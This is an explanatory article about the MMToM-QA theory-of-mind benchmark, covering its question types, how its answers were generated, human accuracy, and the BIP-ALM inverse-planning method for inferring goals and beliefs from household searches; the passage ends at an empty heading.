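# Testing whether language models can infer goals and beliefs from household actions

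## Inferring what someone wants and believes from a search

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe, and to use that to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists have tested children for it since the early 1980s, and AI researchers now test for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In some of these tests, a person is looking for something at home, and the model has to judge what the person wants or where they think the object is.

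*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 600 questions of this kind, includes the following example. Emily walks from the bathroom into the kitchen. She passes a wine glass in plain view on the table, opens a cabinet, closes it and heads for another. A cupcake is in the microwave, which she has not opened, and the cabinets contain no cupcakes. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass.

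The better answer is the cupcake, because someone who wanted a wine glass would have picked up the one on the table. But that argument takes something for granted about Emily's belief, namely that she noticed the glass. If she somehow missed it, then opening cabinets is just what a person looking for a wine glass would do. The possibilities look like this:

| Emily wants | Emily's belief | Passing the table and trying the cabinets |
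|---|---|---|
| a wine glass | there is one on the table | hard to explain |
| a wine glass | there may be one in a cabinet (she missed the one on the table) | expected |
| a cupcake | there may be one in a cabinet | expected |
| a cupcake | there is one in the microwave, and nowhere else | hard to explain |

Emily's actions make some combinations of goal and belief unlikely, but they don't establish either one alone. An observer has to assume something about what she has seen to infer her goal, and has to assume a goal to infer her beliefs. If she wants a cupcake, her walk to the second cabinet suggests that she thinks one could be in there, but if she wants a bag of chips, the walk doesn't show what she believes about cupcakes. In this scene the glass was in full view, which makes the second row of the table unlikely and leaves the third. This is still a judgement about likelihood, and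 Jin and colleagues wrote their questions with that in mind, so neither answer is certain but one fits the observations much better.

Psychologists studied how people infer beliefs and desires together well before this was tested in language models. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) modelled how people make this joint inference. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added a third unknown, what the person can perceive, and modelled how all three are inferred from the person's movements. In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues asked how the ability develops, building on earlier work suggesting that adults make such joint inferences from a person's path.

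### The Sally-Anne test

The classic test of theory of mind covers only half of Emily's problem. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally will act on a false belief, one that does not match the world state (where everything really is).

*"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (Leslie, 2000) reviews how children respond to this story. In a 1985 experiment that Leslie ran with Simon Baron-Cohen and Uta Frith, 85% of normally developing four-year-olds correctly predicted that Sally would look in the basket. The experimenters also asked where Sally had put the marble at first and where it was now, to check that each child had followed the story. Without these questions, they could not distinguish a child who forgot about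 the basket from one who remembers it but cannot imagine Sally being wrong.

Deborah Zaitchik took this precaution further by replacing Sally with a Polaroid camera. The child photographs a toy cat on a chair, someone moves the cat to the bed, and the child has to say where the cat is in the photograph. The steps are nearly the same, but nobody in the problem has a belief. Three-year-olds typically fail both versions and four-year-olds typically pass both. In a study by Leslie and Laila Thaiss, children with autism did almost perfectly with photographs and poorly with beliefs. Leslie takes this as evidence against explaining their errors by weak memory or weak general reasoning, since the photograph task should require those too. A language model may also get a question wrong because it lost track of the marble, or right because it kept track of events well, and neither result would be much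 evidence of how well it understands minds.

The Sally-Anne test separates belief from world state well, but it barely tests whether someone can infer an unknown goal. Leslie points out that predicting where Sally will search requires knowing both that she wants the marble and where she thinks it is, but children taking the test know what she wants from the start, so they don't have to infer it from her behaviour. The text-based tests for language models that grew out of this story have the same gap. Jin and colleagues compared earlier tests and found that the commonly used written ones covered beliefs and knowledge but not goal inference. Some video-based tests did cover goals, typically with simple animated figures.

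### What the person can see

Emily sees only part of the apartment. In the simulation behind MMToM-QA, a person can see everything in the same room except what is inside closed containers. Researchers call this partial observation. It allows a person's beliefs to differ from the actual state of the world, so they may search the wrong cupboard.

Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, a method for making language models reason from another person's point of view, write the process as a loop:

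$$E_t \to O_t \to B_t \to A_t \to E_{t+1}$$

Here $E_t$ is the world state at step $t$, $O_t$ is the part of it that the person observes, $B_t$ is the person's belief after that observation, and $A_t$ is the action they take next. The action changes the world to $E_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. The new belief depends on the previous belief as well as the new observation, so what Emily saw a minute ago still affects what she believes now. Her action depends on both her goal and her belief.

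Suppose Emily wants a cupcake. She comes into the kitchen and sees a wine glass and an apple on the table, but no cupcake. If there is one in the room, it must be in one of the eight cabinets, the microwave or some other closed place. She opens the sixth cabinet, which changes the world slightly (a door is now open) and gives her a new observation, that there is no cupcake inside. She rules that cabinet out, closes it and walks towards the fourth. There is a cupcake in the microwave, but it hasn't influenced her search, because the world state affects her actions only through what she has observed.

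An onlooker can see the world and the person's actions, and has to infer the person's belief and goal from them. A language model given the written version of the story starts with information that Emily lacks, because the description begins with an inventory of the apartment, including cabinets she never opens. This can lead to an error that Qian and colleagues call "perspective leakage", which is answering from the true state of the world when the question is about the person's belief.

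### Two ways to answer the same question

One question in MMToM-QA illustrates that error. Jennifer is in the living room, where she walks to a cabinet and is about to open it. The cabinet holds wine, chips, a remote control and a few other things, but no cupcake. The only cupcakes in the apartment are in the kitchen microwave. If Jennifer has been trying to get a cupcake, is it more likely that she thinks there is one in the cabinet, or that she thinks there isn't?

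The first way to answer is to check where the cupcakes are. They are in the microwave, not the cabinet, which leads to the answer "she thinks there isn't". This is object-location recall, which means answering from where an object really is without considering what the person knows or did. The second way is to start from what Jennifer is doing. Someone who wants a cupcake has little reason to open a cabinet that she believes has none. Jennifer's action makes much more sense if she thinks there is one inside, and that is the correct answer. Action consistency is how well a proposed goal and belief together explain the observed actions, and here it favours the false belief.

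Some questions don't distinguish object-location recall from action consistency. In another example, Elizabeth is about to open a fridge, supposedly to get a bottle of wine, and the fridge does contain one. Both methods lead to the answer that she thinks the wine is in the fridge. A model that always looked up the object's location would get Elizabeth's question right and Jennifer's wrong, but an average over many questions can hide this pattern. A model could also get both right with a cruder trick, always answering that the person expects to find the object in whatever they are about to open. This agrees with action consistency in these two cases but ignores how the person got there.

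### Why simulated homes, and where they came from

In a simulated home, the program that moves the person around contains an explicit goal and an explicit belief about where things are. The researchers can save both at every step and check an answer against them. Filming real people in their kitchens is expensive, raises privacy problems and, most importantly, doesn't capture their beliefs. Homes are also suitable because they are full of closed places where an object might be, and anyone can understand why a person would want a plate or an apple.

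The simulator originated in *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), whose aim was to describe household activities as short programs that a robot could follow. The program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch. The team collected 2,821 programs from online workers and animated the twelve most frequent actions, including walking, grabbing, opening and closing. They used six furnished homes with an average of 357 objects each. They assumed that the character had access to all the information about the home. This limited the setup's use for studying theory of mind, because such a character never needs to search and can't be mistaken about where anything is.

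That changed with *Watch-And-Help* (2020), which Puig, Shu and colleagues published at a conference in 2021. It extended the simulator to several characters, under the name VirtualHome-Social, and added a human-like agent, Alice, who sees only part of her surroundings. Alice has a belief about where objects are and a two-level planner. The upper level tries out many possible courses of action to choose the next subgoal, such as getting a plate onto the table. The lower level works backwards from that subgoal to the steps it requires. At every step Alice updates her belief, makes a new plan and carries out only its first action. Jin and colleagues later used the same planner to produce the searches in MMToM-QA.

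Much therefore depends on whether Alice behaves like a person. The evidence is favourable but limited. Raters found no significant difference in realism between Alice's movements and those of human players. Six volunteers did 30 of the tasks with the same view and choice of actions as Alice. They needed slightly fewer steps, but the gap could be chance (p = .11), and with so few people a modest difference would be easy to miss. Alice did behave differently from humans when a helper was working towards the wrong goal. Humans noticed the conflict and moved on to another part of the task, while Alice kept competing with the helper for the same objects. This weakness probably matters less in MMToM-QA, where people search alone.

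Watch-And-Help tested goal inference. A second agent, Bob, watches Alice complete a task once, such as laying a table with two plates and a wine glass, and then has to help her do the same in a different apartment. Of the goal conditions the model proposed, 85% were correct, and it found 96% of the actual conditions, against 8% and 9% by chance. But Bob sees the finished task, and a model given only the last moment of the demonstration still reached 79% and 75%, so much of the goal could be inferred from the result without considering what Alice believed. When the tasks mixed two activities, the original model's figures fell to 68% and 64%, and Puig and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the combinations of conditions in its training examples.

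The helping stage shows why an assistant needs to infer goals and beliefs. When Bob was given a random goal, he often undid what Alice had just done, even though he was otherwise capable, and their goals conflicted in 40% of episodes. Bob could also speed Alice up just by opening containers, because she then saw what was inside, but his actions could leave her with a false belief about where something was. Qian and colleagues similarly argue that AI assistants in general need to infer what a user knows, intends and may have missed, not just carry out the literal request. A real assistant would rarely get to watch a complete demonstration first, so *NOPA* (2023) adapted the challenge to make the helper infer the goal while the other person is still working towards it.

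## How MMToM-QA is built and how people answer it

Jin and colleagues built MMToM-QA from 134 videos of a person searching a home, which average 36 actions each, and generated 600 questions about them. Half of the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals, where a goal is the object the person is trying to get. There are three types of belief question, with 100 of each, and four types of goal question, with 75 of each. Someone who tossed a coin for all 75 questions of one type could easily score from 39% to 61%, so only large differences between types mean much.

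Every question has two possible answers. It comes with a video clip that runs up to the moment in question, and with a written description of the apartment and of what the person has done so far. A typical apartment contains about 26 objects and 16 containers and surfaces, so most of the description lists what is in the apartment. Jin and colleagues give the average length of the text as 1,595 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but that figure probably counts characters. The text file they released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, is 1.06 megabytes, which leaves fewer than 1,800 characters per question, and the examples they printed in full run to roughly 200 to 300 words.

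### Belief questions

Every belief question supplies a goal as a supposition: if this person has been trying to get a certain object, are they more likely to think that there is one in a certain container, or that there isn't? Jin and colleagues choose an object that the person hasn't come across yet as the supposed goal, so it need not be what the simulated person was really looking for.

In Type 1.1, the person is about to open a container that holds the object. For example, Elizabeth is about to open a fridge with wine in it, and the right answer is that she expects to find wine there. This answer is easy to believe because, in the full version of her search, she has already opened the oven and all four kitchen cabinets without finding any.

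In Type 1.2, the container doesn't hold the object, as with Jennifer and the cabinet that has no cupcake. The right answer is again that the person expects to find the object inside, because they are about to look there. Comparing average scores on the two types can therefore reveal whether a model is relying on where the object actually is. Individual questions can't be compared this way, since Elizabeth and Jennifer are in different apartments and have done different things. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), a study of the internal activity of models that handle images and text, used true-belief and false-belief samples put together by hand from MMToM-QA, because the dataset has no explicit pairs of that kind.

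Type 1.3 questions depend on what the person did earlier. In one example, Charles opens and closes the seventh kitchen cabinet, then the sixth, and then moves towards the dishwasher. He has passed the fridge without checking it. If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think there is one in the fridge? The right answer is no, because someone who thought there might be one would have looked inside or gone back to the fridge.

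This is weaker evidence than Elizabeth's, because Charles may just be working his way around the kitchen and saving the fridge for last. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what counts as evidence about another person's mind, distinguishes between a cabinet that a person has found empty, which counts against the object being there, and one they have never inspected, which remains an open possibility. Charles has never inspected the fridge, so nothing he saw in this search could have convinced him that it has no salmon. The test-taker has to infer from his route that he already thought the salmon wasn't there, or at least thought it unlikely enough to try other places first.

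The crude trick that works for both Elizabeth and Jennifer works for every question of Types 1.1 and 1.2. It can be extended to Type 1.3, where by definition the right answer is always that the person thinks the object isn't in the container. A solver could therefore answer "there is" if the person is about to open the container in the question and "there isn't" otherwise, and get all 300 questions right. A perfect score on these questions wouldn't show whether the solver understands a good deal about the person or knows only this rule.

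### Goal questions

Each goal question offers two objects as answers, and the test-taker has to say which one the person has been trying to get. Three of the four types of goal question include no information about the person's beliefs, so the test-taker must infer them from what the person has seen.

James's search is an example of Type 2.1. He opens and closes the oven, the fridge and the microwave, then leaves the kitchen and walks up to the living-room cabinet. The question is whether he wants a bottle of wine or an apple. The cabinet contains both, so knowing its contents doesn't help. But James closed the fridge without taking either of the two apples inside, so the right answer is the wine, which he hasn't seen yet and presumably expects to find in the cabinet. Jin and colleagues describe this type as goal inference given a true belief, because the wine really is there.

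Type 2.2 is the exception because its question states a belief. For example, Mark is walking towards the seventh kitchen cabinet, which contains a water glass. If he thinks there isn't a water glass in it, is he trying to get a water glass or a cupcake? The right answer is the cupcake, because he wouldn't go to that cabinet for something he believes isn't there. The cabinet has no cupcake either, so he is wrong about both objects, and a test-taker who relied on its real contents would choose the water glass. Of the seven types, this one has the most obvious giveaway. The object in the "if" clause is by definition never the goal, so a test-taker can answer every question of this type correctly without reading the inventory or the actions.

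In Type 2.3, the clip ends a little later, after the person has opened a container and closed it again. In one example, Mary has searched four kitchen cabinets and the dishwasher. She goes to the first cabinet, which has a bag of chips in it, opens it and closes it. The question is whether she is looking for the chips or a condiment bottle. Chips were a good guess while she was walking to the cabinet, but she looked inside and left them there, so the right answer is the condiment bottle, which is in the microwave. Someone who only matched the last container with its contents would pick the chips.

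The person's likely route matters only in Type 2.4. In one example, William opens and closes the first kitchen cabinet, then moves towards the fifth. The options are a wine glass and a dish bowl, and the right answer is the dish bowl, although the fifth cabinet contains only an apple. Jin and colleagues explain that William is heading for the right-hand side of the room, so he might be planning to search everything there, including the dishwasher, which contains a dish bowl.

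William's example is easier to solve from its full text. The first cabinet contained a wine glass that he did not take, which is the same clue as in Mary's case. His direction adds little because the dishwasher also contains a wine glass. Other questions of this type may depend more on the route. Most of Qian and colleagues' remaining errors on MMToM-QA are on this type, Type 2.4, and they say that the person's actions so far in these questions do not single out one goal.

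A rule of thumb also works for most of the goal questions, which is to choose the object the person hasn't come across yet. It follows from the definitions of Types 2.1 and 2.3, and it works for William. Unlike the rule for belief questions, it takes some effort to apply, because the test-taker needs to know what was in every container the person opened and what was in plain view in every room they walked through. This is state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of the world and of what the person has seen as the actions accumulate. With that record, the test-taker only needs to assume that people don't usually walk away from what they are looking for.

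All 600 questions ask about a person's belief or goal, using the person's actions as evidence. None asks what the person will do next. Even Type 2.4, which requires thinking about where the person may be heading, offers a choice between two objects. One appendix of *UserHarness*, by Qian and colleagues, instead describes MMToM-QA as a set of household tasks in which the person may need an item to be clean or repaired before carrying on, and in which the answer can be the next step. None of the seven question types includes either feature. In all of them, the person wants an object and the only obstacle is not knowing where it is.

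In another appendix of the same paper, Qian and colleagues correctly describe the types as questions about where the person thinks an object is and which item the person is searching for. The description in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also matches the original design. The discrepancy could mislead readers when Qian and colleagues report weaker performance on "future-action prediction" in MMToM-QA, by which they apparently mean the goal questions of Type 2.4.

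### How the videos, questions and answers were made

Jin and colleagues used a program to generate the whole test. For each video, the program picks an apartment, a starting situation and a goal. The planner from *Watch-And-Help* then produces the person's search, representing their belief as a probability for each place an object might be. The simulator turns the resulting actions into video with depth information and records the person's belief and true goal.

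The answers don't come straight from that record. Jin and colleagues used a second program, which they call an "ideal observer", to keep a list of every combination of goal and belief that could still explain the search. It has two advantages over any test-taker. It knows exactly what the simulated person has observed, and it has a copy of the planner. In outline, the combinations that remain at step $t$ are

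$$H_t = \{(G, B) : B \text{ fits } O_{1:t}, \text{ and planning from } (G, B) \text{ gives actions consistent with } A_{1:t}\}$$

where $G$ is a possible goal, $B$ is a possible belief, $O_{1:t}$ is everything the person has observed so far and $A_{1:t}$ is everything they have done. (In their appendix, Jin and colleagues write that the observer eliminates a hypothesis if the simulated actions are consistent with the real ones. This must be a slip for "inconsistent", because the procedure would otherwise throw out the good explanations.)

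Mary's search shows how the observer narrows the list of possible goals and beliefs. She has already looked in the fourth cabinet and found it empty, so the observer rules out that she wants a condiment bottle and thinks there is one in there. If she wanted chips, the planner would have her pick up the bag of chips she sees, but in the video she closes the cabinet, so the observer rules out that goal too. Her actions make sense if she wants a condiment bottle and thinks it may be somewhere she hasn't looked, so this combination stays on the list.

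The program makes each question from one hypothesis that is still possible and one that the observer has eliminated, choosing them to fit one of the seven question types. The hypothesis that is still possible is the correct answer. Each moment in a video has at most one question, and Jin and colleagues dropped some questions to balance the types.

So the answer key records the ideal observer's judgment of which of two options better explains the search, not what the simulated person was actually looking for. Mary's microwave also contains a salmon, and if that had been her goal, "condiment bottle" could still have been the right answer, because the only alternative was chips. This fits the wording of the questions, which ask which statement is more likely to be true. It also explains how an option the observer has ruled out can be merely unlikely for everyone else. In Emily's case, the observer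 assumes she saw the wine glass on the table, while a viewer has to allow that she may have missed it.

The answer key is therefore only as good as the planner is at modelling people. Real people sometimes overlook what is in front of them, forget which cupboards they have tried or open a door out of habit. Assuming careful planning and perfect eyesight rules out these explanations. This makes no difference for most of the examples here, because anybody would give the favoured answer. The example of Charles and his fridge is the most likely to cause problems, since people differ in how systematically they search.

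The written descriptions started as filled-in templates. Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, improve the wording without changing the meaning, so that "walktowards 1st kitchencabinet" became something a person might write. GPT-4 did not determine which answers were correct. The process left some inconsistencies. For example, in the written version of his search, James opens a "stove" in a kitchen whose inventory lists an oven but no stove. A human reader will assume they are the same, but a program that matches names exactly may not.

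Jin and colleagues provide another 1,000 simulated videos for training, with the scene, objects, goals and beliefs recorded. They include no example questions, so a model should learn how people search and apply that knowledge, without being able to learn which kind of answer tends to be right. This restriction is important because the right answers are so regular, but someone who has read the definitions of the seven question types can still design a method around those regularities.

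### How people answer

To find out whether people agree with the answer key, Jin and colleagues recruited 180 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and tested them on 120 of the 600 questions. They used three conditions: text-only, video-only and multimodal (text and video together). Five people answered each question in each condition, giving 1,800 answers, or ten per participant on average. A session usually took 20 minutes. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

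| Question type | Multimodal | Text-only | Video-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.1 |
| 1.2 False belief | 96.7 | 95.8 | 64.3 |
| 1.3 Belief from earlier actions | 100 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 90.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief stated | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| 2.3 Goal after looking inside | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 |
| 2.4 Goal from likely route | 88.9 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
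| All belief questions | 97.5 | 91.0 | 73.3 |
| All goal questions | 88.5 | 74.0 | 64.6 |
| Overall | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |

With both video and text, people chose the keyed answer 93.0% of the time, and the majority chose it on all 120 questions. This is the best evidence that the ideal observer's conclusions are sensible, because the participants reached the same ones without knowing anything about the planner. On Type 1.3, every answer matched the key, even though the inference about Charles's fridge had seemed the weakest. The other 480 questions came from the same program but were not checked against people's answers.

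The figures for single types are rough. There were about 17 questions per type, which gave around 86 answers in each condition, so a score of 65% could easily be off by ten points. The gap between 88.9% and 91.7% is too small to interpret, but the larger drops in the text-only and video-only columns are harder to attribute to noise.

The video doesn't show what is inside a container until someone opens it, and the camera doesn't always capture everything in view. The text lists the contents of every container in the apartment, but not where things are relative to each other, which way the person is facing or what they walk past. Jin and colleagues give the example of a person looking for a cupcake. Only the video shows that she is close to the microwave, and you need the text to know that there is a cupcake inside it.

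People were as accurate on Types 1.1 and 1.2 with only the text, because the description makes clear which container the person is about to open, and the answer follows from that. Jin and colleagues point out that written theory-of-mind tests have mainly covered true and false beliefs of this sort, so the lack of pictures probably didn't limit those tests much. On Type 1.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 81.3%. This is understandable, because the text doesn't describe the kitchen's layout and so doesn't indicate that Charles passed the fridge during his search.

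The text-only scores on goals are lower, particularly on Type 2.3 (65.0%) and Type 2.4 (68.3%). The missing layout is an obvious explanation for Type 2.4, at least where the question depends on the person's route. The Type 2.3 score is harder to explain, since the text contains everything needed to answer Mary's question. The inventory places the chips in the first cabinet, and she opens and closes it. People may have found this type difficult because they had to connect a cabinet at the end of the story with one line in a long list of furniture, and notice that she left the chips there, which the description never states. The video shows that she takes nothing. Video-only participants scored somewhat higher than text-only ones on this type, at 76.7%, although there are too few answers for the difference to be conclusive.

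Accuracy in the video-only condition was also lower than one might expect on Types 1.1 and 1.2, at 69.1% and 64.3%. The right answer doesn't depend on what is actually in the fridge, so a viewer who sees Elizabeth reach for the door should be able to answer as well as a reader. It may have been hard to tell from the final frames which container the person was about to open, which readers are told in the text. If so, part of the gap between the conditions comes from unclear footage and has little to do with reasoning about minds.

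Researchers who test language models on the text alone often use 82.5% as the human score. This is the average accuracy of paid participants who spent about two minutes on each question, not the highest accuracy possible without the video. The text could be enough to answer a much larger share of the questions, as Mary's example suggests, and a program that never confuses two cabinets need not make the participants' mistakes. Systems that use only the text have scored well above 82.5%. Yi and colleagues reached 88.3% and 90.9% using two different language models and a conventional program that did part of the bookkeeping. Qian and colleagues reached 91.33% with fixed rules and no language model, and up to 98.5% with a language model.

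A system that scores above 82.5% from text alone therefore made fewer errors than these participants did on the same kind of material, perhaps only because it kept better track of the details. The multimodal figure of 93.0% isn't a limit either, as Liao and colleagues report 95.00% on the test. The pattern in the human scores is more useful than the totals. People found true and false beliefs equally easy, so a model that does well on Type 1.1 and poorly on Type 1.2 isn't making the errors that people make.

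### A smaller set with people at the controls

A planner generated the searches in the main test, so a method could score well by learning the planner's patterns. Jin and colleagues built a second, smaller test set of 40 videos and 120 questions to check for this. They recruited three people who had never used the system, gave them goals and had them control the simulated person through an interface. The searches took place in two apartments that appear in neither the training videos nor the main test.

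The set is valuable because its players are human and may wander, hesitate or check places in an order that no planner would choose. Jin and colleagues describe the data as containing real human belief updates as well as real human actions, but the beliefs are harder to verify. They generated the questions with the same method as for the main test. A simulator can record what was in view on a player's screen, but not whether the player noticed it or remembered it later. A player who overlooked a wine glass would still count as having seen it, so the answer key could be wrong about the player's goal.

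The set also has only three players, and with about 17 questions per type, a single question changes the accuracy for that type by roughly six percentage points. Jin and colleagues give no human accuracy for these questions, so there is no direct check that people agree with the answer key here as they did in the main test. The set can show whether a method's accuracy collapses when people, rather than a planner, choose the actions. The accuracy of their own inference method did not collapse; it scored 77.0% with video and text, compared with 76.7% on the main test.

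## How a goal and a belief are inferred from actions

The method that Jin and colleagues tested on both sets is a form of inverse planning, which means inferring goals and beliefs from how likely they would have made the observed actions. In ordinary planning, someone who wants a cupcake and thinks there may be one in the cabinet decides to go to the cabinet. An observer who sees the trip can work backward to what the person would have to want and think for it to make sense.

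The idea comes from psychology, where Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Baker's later models of how people infer beliefs and desires together, known as Bayesian theory of mind, build on it. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a more recent method of the same family, describes what these models have in common. Each one specifies how a person's mental state leads to actions, assuming the person acts rationally. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the mental state from the actions, multiplying how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how probable it makes the observed behaviour. In simple settings, such models reproduce the judgements of human observers. This is evidence about the observers, but it leaves open whether the people they are watching plan this way.

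### A person as a planner with a partial view

To infer a goal and a belief from actions, the observer first needs a forward model of how someone searches a home. Jin and colleagues use a standard model from planning research, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The POMDP resembles the loop of world, observation, belief and action that Qian and colleagues describe, but it makes the goal and the rule for choosing actions explicit.

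| Symbol | Name | In Emily's search |
|---|---|---|
| $s^t$ | state | where every object is at step $t$, and which doors are open |
| $o^t$ | observation | what she can see: the room she is in, except the insides of closed containers |
| $b^t$ | belief | how probable she considers each possible state |
| $g$ | goal | getting a cupcake |
| $a^t$ | action | walking to the fourth cabinet |
| $\pi(a^t \mid g, b^t)$ | policy | how probable each action is, given her goal and belief |

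The model also specifies what each action does to the world and how much reward the person receives. The goal determines the reward, so someone who wants a cupcake gets no reward for finding a wine glass. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards worth less, so the person has a reason to prefer a short search. A perfectly rational person follows the policy that maximises the total discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r^t$, where $r^t$ is the reward at step $t$.

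A complete belief would need a probability for every possible arrangement of the objects. With 26 objects and 16 places, there are more than $10^{31}$ arrangements. Jin and colleagues therefore split the belief into separate beliefs about where each object is, which takes only about 400 numbers. As a result, finding a plate in the oven can't change the person's belief about where the salmon is.

### From actions back to a goal and a belief

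For any combination of goal and belief, the observer can now calculate how well it explains a whole search:

$$P(g, b^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(b^0) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)\; P(b^\tau \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^\tau)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the goal and the current belief after seeing everything up to step $t$. (Jin and colleagues print $a^{1:t-1}$ there, but their product and their next formula both include the action at step $t$.) The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so to get an actual probability, the observer divides the right side by its total over all combinations of goal and belief.

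The two factors outside the product are priors. $P(g)$ is how likely the goal was before the search began, and $P(b^0)$ is how likely the person was to start with a particular belief. Inside the product, $\pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)$ is the action likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal and belief would do what the person did at step $\tau$. The belief update, $P(b^\tau \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^\tau)$, is the probability of the new belief given the previous one and what the person could see in the current state of the world. Once Emily has looked into a cabinet and found no cupcake, the belief that there is one inside gets a probability close to zero.

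Because the factors multiply, several weak clues can together support a strong conclusion. A single action that makes no sense under a hypothesis can also rule it out, even if the hypothesis explains the other actions well.

The formula follows one sequence of beliefs. A fuller calculation adds up the results for every sequence that could have led to the current belief. If the question is only about belief, it also adds up the results for every goal. Zhang and colleagues write these sums out, while Jin and colleagues avoid them by estimating a single sequence of past beliefs, $\hat b$, from what the person has seen.

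An MMToM-QA question has only two options, so it is enough to divide one posterior by the other:

$$\frac{P(g_1, b_1^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t})}{P(g_2, b_2^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t})} = \frac{\pi(a^t \mid g_1, b_1^t)}{\pi(a^t \mid g_2, b_2^t)} \cdot \frac{P(b_1^t \mid \hat b^{t-1}, s^t)}{P(b_2^t \mid \hat b^{t-1}, s^t)} \cdot \prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \frac{\pi(a^\tau \mid g_1, \hat b^\tau)}{\pi(a^\tau \mid g_2, \hat b^\tau)}$$

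If the result is above 1, the first option is more likely. The right side contains three ratios between the two options: the likelihood of the latest action, the plausibility of the current belief, and the likelihood of all earlier actions. The priors cancel because the method initially treats both goals as equally likely and all locations as equally likely.

In belief questions, both options share the same goal, so the ratio for the earlier actions is exactly 1. In the question about Charles and the fridge, he hasn't looked inside, so his latest move decides the answer, because walking to the dishwasher is less likely if he thinks there is a salmon in the fridge. Jin and colleagues designed this question type to test the use of long-term observation, but in their formula the earlier actions matter only through what they let the person see. In goal questions the two goals differ, so every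 step of the search counts.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. Emily is in a kitchen with a wine glass in full view. She hasn't seen the kitchen's cupcake, which could be in any of four closed containers. At first, the observer considers her two possible goals, getting the glass and getting the cupcake, equally likely.

Emily walks to one of the cabinets. If she wanted the wine glass, she would almost certainly go and pick it up, so the probability that she walks to this cabinet is 0.05. If she wanted the cupcake, she would have four equally good places to start, so the probability is 0.25. The odds are therefore 5 to 1 in favour of the cupcake, which gives it a posterior probability of 5/6, or 0.83. The table adds two more actions, and each comparison starts from even odds.

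| Emily's action | Explanations compared | Probability of the action under each | Odds | Posterior of the better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks to a cabinet | wants the cupcake; wants the wine glass | 0.25; 0.05 | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| closes a container without taking the plate inside | wants the cupcake; wants a plate | 0.95; 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| opens the microwave | thinks the cupcake may be inside; thinks it isn't | 0.25; 0.02 | 12.5 to 1 | 0.93 |

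The plate changes the odds because Emily has opened the container and seen it. The microwave's actual contents don't affect the last row, because she can't see through the door. In the formulas, the world state $s^\tau$ appears only in the factor for belief updates, so it affects the odds only through what she has observed.

If people in this kitchen wanted wine glasses ten times as often as cupcakes, the same walk to the cabinet would give only a 1/3 probability that Emily wants the cupcake. If the two goals are instead equally likely at the start, and Emily finds the cabinet empty and walks to another, her second walk is also evidence. Someone looking for the cupcake would have three places left to search, so she would make that move with probability 1/3. Together, the two walks favour the cupcake by about 33 to 1, a probability of 0.97.

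These figures all assume that Emily noticed the glass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she missed it. She would then search the closed containers whichever object she wanted. The first walk now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07 under the wine-glass goal, and the cupcake's posterior falls from 0.83 to 0.78. However many cabinets she tries, the odds in favor of the cupcake stay below 10 to 1, because she would be just as likely to try each one if she wanted the glass but had missed it.

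### How BIP-ALM does it

Calculating the policy exactly would require running a planner for every hypothesis at every step. Jin and colleagues replaced the planner with a language model that predicts a person's next action. They call their five-step method BIP-ALM, for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models.

1. GPT-4 translates the text into a fixed notation. A sentence about the fridge becomes `In(apple, fridge)`, and the story becomes a list of commands such as "walk towards kitchen". The two answer options become two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief.
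2. A vision program translates the video. It combines the picture and depth information in each frame into a three-dimensional map, puts a box around every object, and records which things are inside or close to which others. It can tell that a container is open because the box around it changes size.
3. The program merges the two records. It matches the actions in the text with those in the video, and cuts the video into one interval per action. If the two records conflict, it keeps the text, because errors are more likely in the video.
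4. It estimates what the person believes at each step. Every location is possible at first, and the program crosses off places as the person sees that the object isn't there. The language model receives a plain list of the places that remain, without probabilities.
5. The program gives the language model the goal, the state and the list of places, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to what the person actually did. It does this for both hypotheses and compares the results.

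Deleting the microwave from the list of places represents the belief that there is no water glass in it. But leaving it on the list only means that the person hasn't ruled it out. For belief questions, Jin and colleagues therefore also try deleting each of the other places. If the action is least likely when the microwave is missing, they conclude that the person thinks the glass could be there.

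With accurate likelihoods, the method will give the same answers as the simple rule that solves all the belief questions. The method derives its answers from a theory of why people open things, but scores alone can't distinguish it from the rule.

The language models were GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and LLaMA 2, with 7 billion. Both are small by current standards. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) them on 20,000 samples from the 1,000 training videos. Each sample pairs a state, a goal and a belief with the action that followed. The training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. The samples included no example questions, but they came from the same planner that produced the main test.

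### What its likelihoods and scores show

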